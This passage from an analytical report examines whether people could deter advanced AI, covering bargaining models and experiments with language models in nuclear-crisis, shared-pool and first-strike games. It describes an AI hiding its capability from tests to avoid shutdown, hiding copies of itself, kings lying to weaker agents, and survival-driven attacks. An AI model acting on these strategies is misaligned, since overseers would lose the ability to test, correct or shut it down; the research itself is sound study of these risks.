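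- AIs can make decisions much faster than people, with effects that are hard to predict.
- The two sides may draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

He also thinks people are likely to be overconfident, because many doubt that AIs could ever be more than obedient tools. If people are certain of winning, they will see no reason to offer a compromise.

An error by the AI could be just as dangerous. In the third row of the first table, it would attack if it put the expected harm at 1 instead of 5. People would be safer if it overestimated the harm, but they can't count on that error lasting if the AI is much better than they are at gathering information.

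It may also be hard to keep a conflict small. Goldstein draws on Schelling's observation that countries limit their wars by recognising the same obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons. AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory of their own, so the mutual restraint that makes sense between two countries might have no equivalent. Without such boundaries, people would find it harder to answer a small seizure with a small punishment, because the AI might take any reply as the start of a total war.

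### While the AI is still the weaker party

For a time, people may be the stronger party. An AI that they could still switch off would face the same problem as the weaker parties in this report. It might deter people by being costly to attack, for example by hiding copies of itself, or by being so useful that they wouldn't want to lose it.

The AI might also pretend to be weak. In another of Mohseni's models, people test an AI and would shut it down if they knew it was highly capable. The AI hides its ability if this means giving up less than it can expect to gain by staying in operation. If staying in operation is worth 100 to the AI and the tests catch 60% of AIs that hide, its expected gain is 40, so it hides if it has to give up less than that.

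As long as highly capable AIs are fairly rare, people then let every AI that appears weak continue. Well-intentioned AIs also hide their ability, since they want to keep running too. Catching an AI hiding its ability therefore tells people nothing about its intentions, and the tests miss many of the cases they were designed to find. Mohseni concludes that people shouldn't decide whether to stop an AI based on its capability alone, because that gives every capable AI a reason to hide.

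People also have the most leverage before the AI becomes independent, so they face the commitment problem of a declining power. They may stop the AI's development even though both sides would be better off if it continued.

In Mohseni's two-period example, the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100. Across a range of assumptions about its later independence and bargaining power, people wastefully stop an indifferent AI in 65% of cases. They wastefully stop a partly trustworthy AI, which gives human welfare a weight of 0.8, in 86% of cases, because it treats them so well in the first period that they have more to lose in the second. They never do so when the weight is 0.998 or more.

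Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in ability would be particularly dangerous because the two sides may not have time to adjust their bargain, as they could if the change were gradual. Some of the things they would most want to bargain over would also shift the balance of power. For example, an AI that agrees to an off-switch becomes weaker as soon as people install it, and people who let an AI improve itself become weaker relative to it as it improves.

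People might also have to deter many AIs. Suppose most of the AIs leave a tenth of their resources to people, while a few selfish ones keep everything and so can grow faster. If monitors take half the resources of every selfish AI they catch, they must catch more than 20% of the selfish AIs to stop them from spreading. If the monitors are AIs from the same population, they become less reliable as selfishness spreads. Suppose they would catch 40% if no monitor were selfish. By Mohseni's formula, the selfish AIs die out if they start as less than half of the population and take over if they start as more than half. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

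Mohseni also suggests that while people can still halt AI development, they should build devices that would commit AIs to particular terms later. If people wait, they will have to negotiate for these devices from a weaker position. Even a device built in time would have to bind an AI that might eventually outthink whoever, or whatever, enforced it.

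## How language models respond to threats and to weaker parties

Researchers can test how current AI systems behave when an opponent threatens them or when they have power over a weaker party. They cannot test whether people could deter a superintelligence, because none exists. The experiments use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text. The researcher describes a situation, gives the model a role and asks what it will do.

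Deterrence can work on such a system only if the system holds back when attacking would leave it worse off. The system must also reasonably estimate r, the chance that the other side will carry out its threat.

### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. He used GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

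On every turn, each side announced what it meant to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides acted at the same time, and the side that acted more aggressively gained territory. A large enough lead won the game.

Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent back down. Payne examined 268 nuclear-level actions, a category whose mildest step is announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of these actions, and after 27% of 285 conditional threats. They backed down even less often after a side had used nuclear weapons, in 18% of cases according to Payne's main text and 14% (4 of 28) according to an appendix. The few successes came from sides that had already shown they would act on their threats.

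These figures are better evidence about compellence than about deterrence. Payne counts a conditional threat as a failure if the opponent either escalated or carried on at the same level. But if a side threatens to retaliate against any further advance and its opponent stays where it is, the threat has worked. If opponents stayed at the same level in half of the 208 failures, 64% of the threats would have been followed by no further escalation. On the other hand, some opponents may have de-escalated for reasons unrelated to the threat.

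The rules also favoured escalation. A side that backed down lost ground to one that didn't, and the scoring didn't count civilian deaths. Threats to destroy cities gained little territory until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one. Several scenarios included warnings to the players that restraint would be disastrous, such as "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation". That makes L, the value of leaving the other side alone, so low that hardly any threat could make waiting look better than attacking.

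No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. Payne suggests that the models may have treated every concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scenarios had described concessions in much the same way, so the models may behave differently elsewhere.

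One of the two states, Alpha, was much weaker in conventional forces, with 39% of the total conventional power and 16 army divisions against 140. But it had 57% of the nuclear power, with 1,944 warheads against 347, so it was hardly a weak party overall. Alpha won 10 of the 18 games between different models. If each side had an even chance in every game, Alpha would win at least 10 of them 41% of the time. Alpha was also the aggressor in every game, so the results can't show how its conventional weakness affected its chances.

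### How opponents judged GPT-5.2's resolve

GPT-5.2's games show more clearly how the models estimated r. It lost all four of its games without a deadline against other models, despite having the larger nuclear arsenal. Over the whole tournament it made 241 conditional threats, compared with Claude's 34, and often failed to carry them out, so its opponents learned to discount them.

In its eight games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons every time and won six. In one game, it held back for 18 turns while Gemini came to treat its threats as bluffs, then ordered several nuclear strikes as defeat approached. Gemini's inference was reasonable, but it was based on turns when GPT-5.2 still had time to recover. A party's past restraint may be a poor guide to what it will do when it is about to lose everything.

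Payne also included the kind of risk that Schelling thought could make a threat believable. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming something more aggressive. At 10% a turn, the chance of at least one accident over five turns is 41%. The models still took such actions repeatedly. Three choices ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini made one of them deliberately, while in the other two GPT-5.2 chose lesser actions that escalated by accident.

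### Power over agents that can't hit back

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) tested what models do when they have power over others. Four copies of the same model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each can normally take up to $30 a round. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to $120, so together they can take $60 a round without shrinking the pool. If they leave less than $12, the pool collapses permanently.

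In the equal version, all four choose at the same time. In the other versions, one agent chooses last, after seeing what the others have taken. A "boss" has the same $30 limit as everyone else, while a "king" can take everything that is left. In the last version, the king can also lie to the others about the size of the pool.

Borah tested eleven models. On average, the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds was 34.5% lower with a boss than in the equal version, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. The table gives the results for six of the models, with five runs in each version.

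| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The weaker agents can't harm the king, so only what he gains by leaving them alone can protect them. In this game he gains a lot. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. Suppose the three weaker agents take $15 each, which leaves $75. If the king takes all of it, he earns 25 and the game ends. If he takes $15 like the others, he earns 5 from that and 15 from the remaining $60, or 20 in all. He can do this every round, for a total of 240.

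A selfish king therefore has the same reason for restraint as Olson's stationary bandit. In their successful runs, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until the final round, when they took a large share. Most of the other kings behaved like roving bandits. GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96% of what was left and destroyed the pool almost at once.

Borah also gave six of the models separate questions that offered a choice between taking as much as possible immediately and a sustainable strategy that yielded more over several rounds. All six chose the sustainable strategy at least 92% of the time, so they could apparently identify the better strategy even though they didn't follow it in the game. This is worrying for the weaker agents in the game and for deterrence, because both depend on the stronger party acting on such a comparison, and an AI may be able to work out that an attack would leave it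 worse off and still attack.

Borah based the game on an experiment that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker ran with people. GPT-4o's kings behaved most like the human ones, while smaller models took three to four times as much. The people played only once, so they had less reason for restraint than the models, which played repeated rounds.

The weaker agents could leave less for the king by taking more themselves, much as Leeson's villagers kept their stores low, but this would also run down the pool. They couldn't punish him, talk to each other or form a coalition. The study therefore shows how these models treat defenceless copies of themselves, but not whether a threat would have restrained them.

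### First strikes between equals

Agents of equal strength may attack because they fear being attacked first. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) gave two agents a choice each period between attacking, which ended the game, and doing nothing. The prompt ranked the outcomes in the same order as Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma. From best to worst, they were attacking a peaceful opponent, peace, a mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing.

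In the basic version, the agents didn't know how many periods there would be and couldn't communicate. Each of the other versions changed one thing. Chupilkin ran 20 games for each of four models in each version, or 320 games in total. The table shows how many ended in war. The figures for individual models are calculated from the averages and differences Chupilkin reports.

| Model | Basic version | Third agent added | Agents know the last period | Agents can send messages |
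|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Every version had a limit of ten periods. When Chupilkin told the agents about the limit, every game ended in war, and three quarters of those wars began in the first period. The agents often reasoned backwards from the last period, as the rivals do in Selten's chain-store paradox. They acted on this reasoning, though Selten doubted that a sensible manager would.

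Some of the increase with a third agent occurred because three agents have more chances to start a war than two. If each agent had attacked as often as in the basic version, about 71% of the three-agent games would have ended in war. Most of the remaining increase of ten percentage points came from Claude Sonnet, which had never attacked in the basic version.

There were fewer wars when agents could message each other, and just knowing that they would be able to talk seems to have made them more peaceful from the start. Reading reassuring messages can hardly explain the difference, because nearly all the wars began in the first period, with or without messaging, and agents could read each other's messages only from the second period onwards.

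When agents could communicate, wars in which both sides attacked fell from 27 to 7. Wars in which only one side attacked went from 25 to 27, so peaceful agents were attacked about as often as before. In some later periods, GPT-5 tried to prevent surprise attacks by proposing that each side announce an attack one round in advance. The agents couldn't enforce such a rule or check each other's intentions by reading each other's code.

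Any attack ended the game, so the victim could never retaliate. An attacker risked only a simultaneous attack and the loss of future peace. An agent that expected its opponent to attack had no reason to hold back and no way to make the opponent regret attacking.

### Whether role-play shows what an AI with real stakes would do

An earlier experiment shows how much a model's behaviour can depend on how its situation is described. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed two agents next to each other on a grid with no food. Each had 20 units of energy and would die when this ran out. An agent could share its energy or kill the other and take what it had. The instructions described no loss or risk to the attacker.

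GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials. When the researchers added one sentence telling it that it was a player in a simulation game, the rate fell to 16.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's attack rate fell from 50% to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. The other five models never attacked, with or without the added sentence, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared its energy.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since the attacks became rarer when the model was told it was in a game. But the agents were in a simulation both times, and only the description changed. The word "game" might simply make a model write friendlier text. The study also seems to have run very few trials, since every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which would fit six trials of each kind. If so, chance alone would produce a gap as large as GPT-4o's about 8% of the time.

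Payne gave his models even more elaborate roles. One was a leader described as unpredictable, cunning and prone to dramatic gestures. In that role, Gemini described its unpredictability as a tool. Payne points out that the models behaved differently from one another even with the same instructions, so the roles can't explain all of their behavior. But some of what looks like a model's own strategy may come from its assigned role.

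A model that loses one of these games loses nothing outside it. Its developer doesn't delete or retrain it, and it starts the next game unchanged. These experiments therefore can't show whether an AI facing a real threat of deletion would be more cautious or would fight harder because it had more to protect.

It is also unclear what a threat would have to endanger. In another test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure, which meant crossing a poisoned area that would soon kill them. GPT-4o obeyed every time when the path was safe but only a third of the time when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed. If an AI really cared more about its task than its survival, threatening to destroy it would deter it only if being destroyed would also stop it from finishing the task.

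Results for one model are a poor guide to its successors. GPT-4o attacked in most of the survival trials and GPT-4.1 in none. GPT-4o's kings preserved the shared pool in every run when they couldn't lie, but the newer GPT-5's kings never did. Models from the same company can also look peaceful in one game and aggressive in another. Claude Sonnet was the least warlike model in Chupilkin's games, while Claude Sonnet 4 used nuclear weapons in 86% of its games in Payne's tournament. Newer models have since replaced most of those in these experiments, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and all three that Payne tested.

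None of the four experiments varies how much harm a weaker side could do in return, so none tests deterrence theory's main prediction. In the running example, attacking is no longer worthwhile once the victim's weapons have more than an 18% chance of surviving. A researcher could give a model those payoffs, raise the chance gradually and see when the model stops attacking. Borah's game could also test this if the weaker agents could spend resources to destroy some of what the king had taken.
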